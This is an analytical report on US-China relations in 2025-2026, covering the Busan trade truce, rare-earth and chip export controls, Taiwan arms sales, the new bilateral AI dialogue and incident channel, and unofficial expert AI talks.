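For a few days the two governments gave conflicting accounts of whether they had been in contact about China's export controls. Greer told Fox News that Washington had learned of the controls from public sources and asked for a telephone call, which Beijing "deferred". MOFCOM replied on 14 October that it had notified Washington beforehand through a channel for discussing export controls, and that working-level trade officials had met the previous day. In the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, *Beijing, Washington had talks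 on trade "at the working level"* raised the possibility that the Americans who received the notice had failed to tell Greer. That would explain both accounts, but it would also mean that Trump called the controls "a real surprise" even though the channel had worked as the Chinese intended.

MOFCOM did not dispute that Beijing had put off the call. The delay resembled the unanswered calls of earlier crises, but it was much shorter, and officials below Greer kept meeting.

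He Lifeng spoke with Bessent and Greer by video, and MOFCOM announced that he would lead a delegation to Malaysia from 24 to 27 October. In Kuala Lumpur the negotiators agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and the Chinese controls of 9 October together. Bessent then said the 100 percent tariff was effectively off the table. Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and Washington afterwards confirmed that it would not impose the tariff, according to TVB's *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). The tariff threat may have hurried the negotiators, but Trump also made a concession by suspending a rule that was already in force.

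### The Busan terms

The two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed. The table combines the White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), with the one from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM).

| Subject | Washington's part | Beijing's part |
|---|---|---|
| **Fentanyl** | Cut the fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% | Stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others worldwide |
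| **Other tariffs** | Keep 24 points of the reciprocal tariff suspended until 10 November 2026 | Keep its own 24 points suspended, and suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since 4 March |
| **Export controls** | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year | Suspend the controls of 9 October for one year |
| **Shipping** | Suspend its port fees and related measures for one year | Suspend its countermeasures for one year |
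| **Farm goods** | None | Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years |

Washington's list was more specific about what China had agreed to do. Only that list included the soybean quantities and a promise of general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which the White House said would in effect remove controls dating back to 2023. The White House also said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, where MOFCOM referred only to "individual cases involving relevant enterprises". MOFCOM listed American commitments on investment and a Chinese promise to resolve the TikTok dispute, neither of which the White House mentioned. It also said Washington would remove "the 10-percent so-called 'fentanyl tariffs'", which suggests the whole tariff would end, although half of it remained.

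The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, found the two governments' lists "generally consistent", and they did match on the main exchanges. But as of January 2026 the governments had released no joint text for Busan, although they had published one for both Geneva and Stockholm, which covered much less. Where the lists differ, either government can be accused by the other of breaking a promise it never publicly made. The Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026 that some observers thought China had carried out its side unevenly.

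The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was the most surprising part of the exchange. The Biden administration had refused to ease its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, but Trump suspended a national security rule in return for minerals, six weeks after issuing it. He gave up only the newest restriction, since the chip controls and the Entity List stayed in force. Still, Beijing had reason to conclude that it could bargain over export controls if it held something Washington needed. When the suspension began, China's commerce ministry said the two countries would keep discussing what to do after the year ended, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

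### Channels outside trade

The responses to the 2025 tariffs that Hammond and Burkhart list for China were all commercial: tariffs of its own, export controls, blacklisting of companies, investigations and an import ban on one company's gene sequencers. Beijing announced nothing that year like its eight countermeasures of August 2022. It probably had less use for suspending talks this time, because rare-earth controls hurt American manufacturers directly and Trump, unlike Biden, did not much want the talks that China had cut in 2022.

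Military contact continued at a low level. On 2 and 3 April officers from the two countries held a working group of the maritime safety talks in Shanghai, and Trump announced the 34 percent tariff during the meeting. The two sides had presumably arranged the meeting before anyone knew the rate, so it is weak evidence of how either military would have behaved later that month. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, missed the annual security conference in Singapore at the end of May, where he could have met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Dong and Hegseth first spoke on 9 September, by video, and met in Kuala Lumpur the day after the Busan summit, both times during the truce. Rates above 100 percent lasted only about five weeks, too short to test whether the military channels would have survived a long trade war.

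Drug cooperation was most at risk because Washington had made it the reason for a tariff. Beijing had suspended such cooperation in 2022 over an issue unrelated to drugs, and in February 2025 it warned that the tariff would damage future cooperation. It retaliated against American goods that year but continued to tighten some of its drug laws, controlling two more fentanyl ingredients that summer.

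It is hard to tell whether the fentanyl tariff produced the promises China made at Busan. China had never faced a tariff that would fall if it acted on fentanyl, and it did promise to stop shipping certain chemicals. But it had been adding controls and arresting traffickers since the Woodside summit, when the incentive was the removal of one institute from the Entity List. Washington could have offered to drop the remaining 10 points of the tariff in return for further action, until the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including this one, in February 2026.

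Washington dropped cooperation with China on climate and AI for reasons that had little to do with tariffs. Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, before any of the new tariffs, and showed no interest in reviving John Kerry's climate talks. The AI talks had lapsed by then. In 2025 the two governments dealt with AI mainly as an export control problem, arguing over chip-design software and Huawei's chips.

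## Rare-earth controls and probes of US chip firms as retaliation

By 2025 China could retaliate by withholding materials that American factories needed and by investigating American chip companies with large sales in China. Unlike tariffs, these measures did not depend on how much China bought from the United States. Both hurt businesses that would complain to the White House, whereas suspending talks mostly inconveniences officials.

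China had considered using rare earths for retaliation long before it had the legal tools to do so. In 2010, after a collision involving a Chinese fishing boat in disputed waters, it stopped shipments to Japan but never admitted it. The United States, the European Union and Japan later challenged its export quotas at the World Trade Organization, and China lost. In 2019, during the first trade war, Xi visited a magnet factory and state media asked whether rare earths would become a "counter-weapon", as Sanderson (2026) recounts in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*. China did not use them that time, but it passed an export control law in 2020 and detailed rules for dual-use (civilian and military) goods in 2024. These allowed officials to restrict exports on grounds of national security.

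### What rare earths do

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Most are not especially rare, but they occur mixed together in ore, and separating them can take hundreds of chemical stages. Magnets account for about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The most important type combines neodymium with iron and boron, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps it stay magnetic when hot. Electric cars, wind turbines, industrial robots and missile guidance systems need these magnets. Other rare earths go into jet engine coatings, radar and medical scanners.

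In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets. New refineries in the United States and Malaysia reduced its share of refining to 85 percent in 2025, Hiru News reported, citing a later IEA study. A new mine elsewhere does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there. But China also depends on imports. Much of its ore for the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, such as dysprosium, comes from Myanmar, where rebels control most of the mines.

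### How the licences work

China has mostly restricted rare earths through licences rather than bans. A Chinese exporter must apply to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), describe the foreign buyer and the final use, and wait for approval. Sanderson reports that German carmakers had to promise in a letter, for each batch of magnets, not to use them for military purposes. A delay of a few weeks can stop a factory that keeps small stocks, and officials can blame the delay on paperwork. Beijing also learns from the applications which foreign companies depend on which metals, something those companies often do not fully know themselves.

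MOFCOM exempted electronic products with built-in magnets from the April 2025 licence requirements, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This suited China's industrial policy, which favours exporting finished goods over raw metals.

### From gallium to the seven rare earths

China began with controls on materials other than rare earths. On 3 July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and in infrared equipment, and it added antimony in 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of all three to the United States, along with any dual-use goods for the American military. The ban also applied to companies in third countries, so a European firm could not legally resell Chinese gallium to an American customer, according to the law firm GVW (2025).

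On 4 April 2025, the day it announced its 34 percent tariff, China began requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covered exports to all countries, not only the United States. Sanderson doubts that this was purely retaliation. Rebels in Myanmar had recently put a 20 percent levy on rare earth exports, and shipments to China in March were 89 percent lower than a year earlier, so Beijing had reason to conserve its supply. The shortage may help explain why China chose heavy rare earths, though the tariff better explains the timing.

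The licensing requirement quickly reduced exports. Exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May, and magnet exports dropped sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed lines. Britain imported 59 tonnes of magnets in June, down from more than 100 tonnes a year earlier. Once MOFCOM started granting licences, the magnet trade recovered, and by July American imports were back at their 2024 average. China's magnet exports for the whole of 2025 were higher than in 2024, although exports of the seven controlled elements themselves fell. The IEA found that buyers continued to pay a significant premium for magnets made outside China.

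A few weeks of disruption were enough to worry manufacturers, and Sanderson thinks the controls probably influenced Trump's decision to cut tariffs. China achieved this without giving up its export business.

### The 0.1 percent rule

On 9 October 2025, China went much further, adding five more rare earths to its export controls and restricting processing equipment, battery technology, graphite and superhard materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value.

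Suppose a German factory makes a $2,000 motor whose magnets contain $6 of Chinese dysprosium. The threshold for the motor would be $2, so the factory would need Beijing's permission to ship it to the United States. The neodymium in the magnets would not count, because MOFCOM did not list it. If the factory's customer put the motor into a $40,000 car, the threshold for the car would be $40, and the $6 of dysprosium would fall below it.

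A separate clause covered items made with Chinese rare-earth technology. MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users and for companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. Washington had adopted the same ownership threshold in the Affiliates Rule ten days earlier. MOFCOM would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs quoted a report that ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, was preparing for disruption.

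The IEA estimated that full implementation would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure measures how much output depends on the materials, and a system that approved most applications would do far less damage. Most of the package never took effect because China suspended it on 7 November. Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the battery and graphite controls were due to start on 8 November and the rules on foreign-made goods on 1 December.

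### The cases against chip companies

Chinese regulators used three different areas of law against American chipmakers.

| Target | Opened | Legal basis | Earlier US measure | Result before Busan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Micron** | 31 March 2023 | Cybersecurity review | Chip controls, October 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, 21 May 2023 |
| **Nvidia** | 9 December 2024 | Anti-monopoly law and the terms of a 2020 merger approval | Chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Preliminary finding of a violation, 15 September 2025 |
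| **US makers of analog chips** | 13 September 2025 | Anti-dumping rules, against exports at unfairly low prices | 23 Chinese organisations added to the Entity List, 12 September 2025 | None |
| **Qualcomm** | 10 October 2025 | Anti-monopoly law, over its purchase of the Israeli chip firm Autotalks | Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | None |

Micron was a convenient first target because it makes memory chips, which Chinese customers could also buy from South Korean and domestic suppliers. Chinese companies also hoped to replace American suppliers of analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage. In both cases, retaliation also helped domestic industry.

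The Nvidia case depended on seven conditions the company accepted in April 2020, when China's market regulator approved its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. Among other things, Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, could not force them to buy products together and had to keep its chips compatible with rival networking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). From 2022, American export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, which made the supply condition hard to meet. In September 2025 the regulator did not explain what Nvidia had done wrong.

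The regulator kept two of the conditions secret. In December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Nvidia had agreed not to move certain key technology to the United States to win approval. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the secret conditions, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). Nvidia could ask the regulator to lift the conditions after six years, starting in 2026, but the regulator decides whether to lift them.

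China opened the analog chip case the day before the Madrid trade talks and announced the Nvidia finding on their second day. That timing makes it hard to see the two actions as ordinary enforcement. The complaints could still have some merit, since a regulator can pursue a real violation at a politically useful moment.

### What Busan paused

The White House's list of the Busan terms did not name the chip companies that China was to stop investigating, and it gave no deadline. It included antitrust and anti-dumping cases but did not clearly cover the Micron review, which had already ended in a ruling, or China's conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox.

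China paused some of its mineral controls and kept others.

| Chinese control | After Busan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US** | Paused until 27 November 2026 | Pause extended to 27 January 2027 |
| **Ban on dual-use goods for the US military** | Stayed in force | In force |
| **Licences for seven rare earths** | Stayed in force, with general licences promised | In force |
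| **Package of 9 October 2025** | Paused until 10 November 2026 | Pause extended to 10 January 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) report the extensions. The White House overstated the effect of the promised general licences by treating them as an end to the controls. A general licence can make repeat shipments easier, but it leaves the licensing system in place. Exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven elements in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

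### Does economic retaliation spare other talks?

One argument is that Beijing no longer needs to suspend talks because it has stronger ways to respond. The record on trade and technology disputes mostly supports this. China announced the gallium export licences three days before Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen arrived in Beijing in July 2023, and still received her. In 2025 it restricted rare earths without announcing any suspension of dialogue. On 5 August 2026 it retaliated against American import bans by tightening controls on drone parts, sanctioning seven American companies and opening a national security investigation that could cover printers and copiers, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that studies export controls. The official AI dialogue took place the following month.

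Beijing also has a good reason to keep talking while it restricts exports. It can exchange a licence or a dropped investigation for lower tariffs or looser chip controls only if negotiators meet. This incentive protects the trade talks most directly, but it also helps the AI dialogue as long as that takes place within those talks.

But having economic weapons did not stop China from suspending talks over Taiwan. When it halted the arms control talks in July 2024, its export licensing for gallium had been in force for almost a year, and it had also sanctioned American arms companies five days earlier. The calm of 2025 may also be partly due to Trump's indifference to most dialogues.

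The opposite argument is that supply controls create new reasons for a rupture. The October package led Trump to suggest calling off the Busan meeting within a day. Cutting a climate dialogue had never provoked a similar response. A government can usually predict what it will lose by suspending talks, but it cannot be sure how far another country will go in response to threats against its car and defence industries.

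Beijing has already used mineral controls against Japan in a dispute over Taiwan. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would help to defend the island, China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users. It later barred such exports to 20 named Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. If China did the same to the United States over an arms sale, Washington would probably retaliate, drawing the trade talks into the Taiwan dispute. This would be much riskier than Beijing's older practice of cancelling generals' visits.

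Economic retaliation seems to make China less likely to walk out of talks over trade or technology, and Washington more likely to do so. This may change as other countries find new suppliers. Washington committed almost $3 billion to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026, and Japan's rare earth demand fell by 30 percent from its 2010 level after China cut off its supply. But replacing China will take years. Outside China, the IEA expects existing magnet factories and their planned expansions to meet less than a fifth of demand in 2035.

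## November 2025 to December 2026: summits, Taiwan arms and a new AI dialogue

Seven weeks after the Busan summit, the Trump administration approved a record $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan. China sanctioned American companies and held military drills, but it does not appear to have suspended any talks with Washington. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but kept arguing about Taiwan, chips and the copying of AI models.

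### The record package of December 2025

Washington announced the arms sale on 17 December 2025. Nine days later China's foreign ministry sanctioned 20 American defence companies and ten executives, and on 29 and 30 December Chinese forces held live-fire exercises around Taiwan. Beijing was also in a dispute with Japan over Taiwan that month, so the arms sale was probably not the only reason for the exercises.

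China had suspended contacts over much smaller sales. In 2010 it suspended senior military visits over a $6.39 billion package, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over sales of about $1 billion. The size of a sale evidently does not reliably predict whether a suspension will follow.

By December 2025 China had less cooperation to suspend, because the arms control, climate and AI talks had already stopped. It also had more to lose than in 2024, because the trade truce was new and Trump was due to visit Beijing. Sanctioning arms makers, which sell little in China, let Beijing protest without risking the truce or the visit. Each of these reasons could explain why China chose sanctions over suspending cooperation, so the episode cannot show which mattered most.

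### The $14 billion package that Trump held back

A second package, worth about $14 billion, was already pending. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and an air defence radar, all for the T-Dome, Taiwan's layered air defence network, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that Congress had already informally approved the sale, though Trump still had to announce it.

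When Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi warned him that missteps over Taiwan could push the two countries into "conflict". Trump said afterwards that he would "make a determination" about the sale, and that month he called arms for Taiwan a possible bargaining chip with China. A week after the summit, Taiwan's government said Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*).

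In June Trump said of the arms sale, "We're looking at that", according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). He also suggested that he would discuss it with Taiwan's president, William Lai, which would itself have angered Beijing. Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reported that Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, predicted on 4 August that Trump would soon submit the package to Congress and said that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales. Trump had not submitted it when Xi came to Washington in September.

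Days after Xi left, Taiwan's defence minister insisted that American arms sales were unchanged, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). In October eNCA quoted a US official as saying the chances of Washington splitting the package into smaller sales "have gone way up". The German Marshall Fund published *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026) in November, and Trump seems to have still been holding the package in early December.

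Beijing can reasonably claim some credit for this. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might wait because the presidents were due to meet twice more in 2026. With a summit every two or three months, a large sale always risked spoiling the next one. China's suspensions of military talks in 2008 and 2010 had mostly failed to prevent arms sales, but the summits may have delayed one for most of a year without China suspending anything.

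Other explanations for the delay are plausible. American officials said in May that they were checking whether they had enough weapons for operations against Iran. Taiwan's parliament did not pass the $25 billion spending bill expected to pay for the system until that month, so Taiwan lacked the money for part of the delay. If Trump splits the package, China will not have a single very large sale to protest against, like those in 2008 and 2010.

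China did withhold one military contact over the package, the proposed visit by the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, but other military contact continued.

### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk about AI

The weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing were not calm. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed several disputes:

- The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms for satellite imagery that had helped Iran strike American forces.
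- The Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply.
- Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI.
- Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

In February 2023 Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon was seen over Montana. In 2026 neither president cancelled the summit over these disputes. Trump seems to have wanted it more than Blinken's critics in Congress had wanted his trip, and none of the disputes produced images like those of the balloon.

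The presidents agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after eighteen.

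The two governments described the summit differently. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) also uses that phrase, but gives "fairness and reciprocity" as the basis of the relationship. It announced a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment but did not mention Taiwan, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* pointed out.

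By September the Chinese version of the phrase was one word longer and read "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". As with the military talks in 2023, the addition gives Beijing a condition that it could accuse Washington of breaking in a future dispute.

### The first AI dialogue, inside the trade talks

The AI talks almost didn't happen in time for the September summit. On 4 September, Chen reported for Reuters that officials were planning a dialogue for mid-September, that Bessent would lead the American side, and that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. On 17 September, a week before the presidents met, ChinaFile still described the timing, participants and agenda as unsettled.

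The dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That wording is accurate because diplomats and technology officials had held the earlier AI talks, in Geneva in 2024.

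The change of hosts also changed who led the AI talks. The negotiators in charge in New York already bargained over export controls, the subject that had divided the two sides in Geneva. Their role gives China more reason to attend, but it also makes the AI talks depend on how the trade talks go.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. The American wording below is as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese wording is from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

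| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next meeting** | By November | In November 2026 |
| **Channel for incidents** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese list never uses the term, and Xi was still speaking of AI in November. The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology. But superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, so an official who took the American name literally could argue that an accident with a less capable model did not need to be reported.

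The dates differ more than they seem to, because an October meeting would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese wording. Still, both versions set a deadline, which the Geneva talks never had.

Neither government defined what counted as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Two months later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In early December the channel was still an agreement to set up a line, and there was no public sign that either side had used one, though some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone".

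The Board of Trade took months to start work after the presidents first agreed to it in May. The White House said in September that the board had begun operating that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's commerce ministry dated the board's first meeting to 13 November.

The two militaries also had not finished a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but agreed to conclude one "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The groups would have to meet during a dispute to do this, and US–China channels have often failed at such times.

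### Distillation, AI exports and rented chips

The two governments were also in dispute over AI itself. On 8 September, twelve days before the New York dialogue, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, although American developers restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials in talks in July had defended distillation as a standard technique. Both governments still attended the New York dialogue.

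On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain Chinese models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance. The draft threatened Washington much less than the rare-earth controls of October 2025 had, because American companies mostly compete with Chinese models and do not depend on them.

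The American rule of 16 November was a more serious test, because the Commerce Department issued it as Trump was leaving for Asia. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting time on them in foreign data centres, which was legal. The new rule restricted this in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026):

- **Shipments:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington thinks the risk of diversion to China is higher. American companies running data centres there are exempt.
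- **Rented computing power:** Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China have 90 days to obtain a licence, or may lose access to American chips. Systems that serve online shops and social media are exempt.

Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, thought the rule would affect China much more than adding another company to the Entity List.

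The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department had drafted a new restriction on Chinese AI while he was leading the AI talks with China. He seems to have seen no contradiction, having said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would keep competing while working together to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

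China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists". It also asked for talks in the same statement (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The ministry had responded similarly to the Affiliates Rule a year earlier.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

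Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The chip rule took effect the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump and Xi also held a three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin.

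On Taiwan, Xi said that the United States "should do the right thing and avoid major disruptions" to relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's embassy said it had also warned Washington of "major disruptions" before Nancy Pelosi's visit in 2022, after which Beijing took the eight countermeasures. According to a Reuters account in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Xi asked Washington to "keep doing the right thing", which would imply that he was content with Trump's conduct so far, and the hold on $14 billion of weapons gave him reason to be.

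Xinhua also quoted Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. President Bill Clinton had said the same in Shanghai in 1998, so this was not a new concession.

Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Lima in 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had applied the principle of human control only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Bessent's account, it now extends to conventional war.

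Xinhua's report says that Xi urged human control of AI, but it does not mention the military or an agreement. Bessent may have been describing a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have made a general remark sound more definite than it was. Even if he was right, "major military actions" is vague, and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance.

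### Did the November AI exchange take place?

Nothing public shows that the dialogue met separately in November. In a 10 November speech, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes still described the talks as due a week later. After the summit, neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account on CNBC mentioned a separate session, and no list of participants seems to exist.

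The most likely explanation is that the presidents' conversation, perhaps with some discussion among their advisers, replaced the planned meeting. Bessent had spoken of Shenzhen and the dialogue almost as one event. Replacing the meeting this way would let both governments say they had kept their promise, since the Chinese text promised only an "exchange". It would also mean that specialists had not met on AI since September. The presidents also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan in their hour together, which left little time to discuss testing methods.

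Alternatively, officials may have let the date slip. That could be the start of another lapse like the one that ended the Geneva talks, but one missed month is weak evidence, especially since both presidents still spoke well of the subject.

### Retaliation and the end of the truce

China had not visibly retaliated against the chip rule by 21 November, when AsiaOne reported only that it had vowed to. It also extended the pause on its gallium export ban. Beijing may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. It can also retaliate without announcing anything, by fulfilling its trade promises more slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step". China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but it had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and its rare-earth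 exports were far below their level before the trade war escalated.

News reports give different end dates for the trade truce because the date changed. The terms agreed at Busan ran until 10 November 2026. On 23 September, the day before the White House summit, negotiators extended them by two months, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). The truce therefore expires on 10 January 2027, as both Ng and AsiaOne report. The Chinese list of September results mentions the extension but not its length.

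Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials had left them to decide on the next truce extension and on a plan for each side to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. If the 90 days for foreign data centres run from mid-November, they end in mid-February, about five weeks after the truce expires. The chip rule could therefore begin to hurt Chinese AI companies when no truce is in force.

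## Unofficial AI talks that continued through official freezes

Between late February 2024 and June 2026, the American and Chinese governments held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva. Over the same period, a group of American and Chinese experts with no power to commit either government held five rounds, and several other unofficial groups also met.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 Tsinghua University in Beijing hosted a conference with a session on governing AI. Afterwards people from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, about starting a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy recounted this in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Fu and John Allen, a retired American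 general who was then president of Brookings, led the first round in October 2019, the South China Morning Post reported. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, later took over the American team. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings.

The organisers published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos on failures mattered most. If one military believes the other does not understand how unreliable AI weapons can be, it will expect its rival to rush them into service and will be tempted to cut corners too. The memos weakened that reason to cut corners by showing that experts on both sides knew about the failures.

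Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents with AI weapons in which either country could have been at fault. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

The two sides also found that they used the same words differently. At the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they compared their governments' definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Each team compiled its own glossary rather than try to agree on shared definitions, and Brookings published the American one. By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds and each side had released three reports on terminology, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy. That is a modest output for almost seven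 years, but official talks on such subjects are slow too. Xiao pointed out that five nuclear powers took ten years to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists, and not only American and Chinese ones. The founders were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the first meeting with two partners, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now organises the series. The scientists have issued a statement at each of their five meetings:

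- **Ditchley Park, England, 18–20 October 2023:** They called for global action on AI safety. The dates come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).
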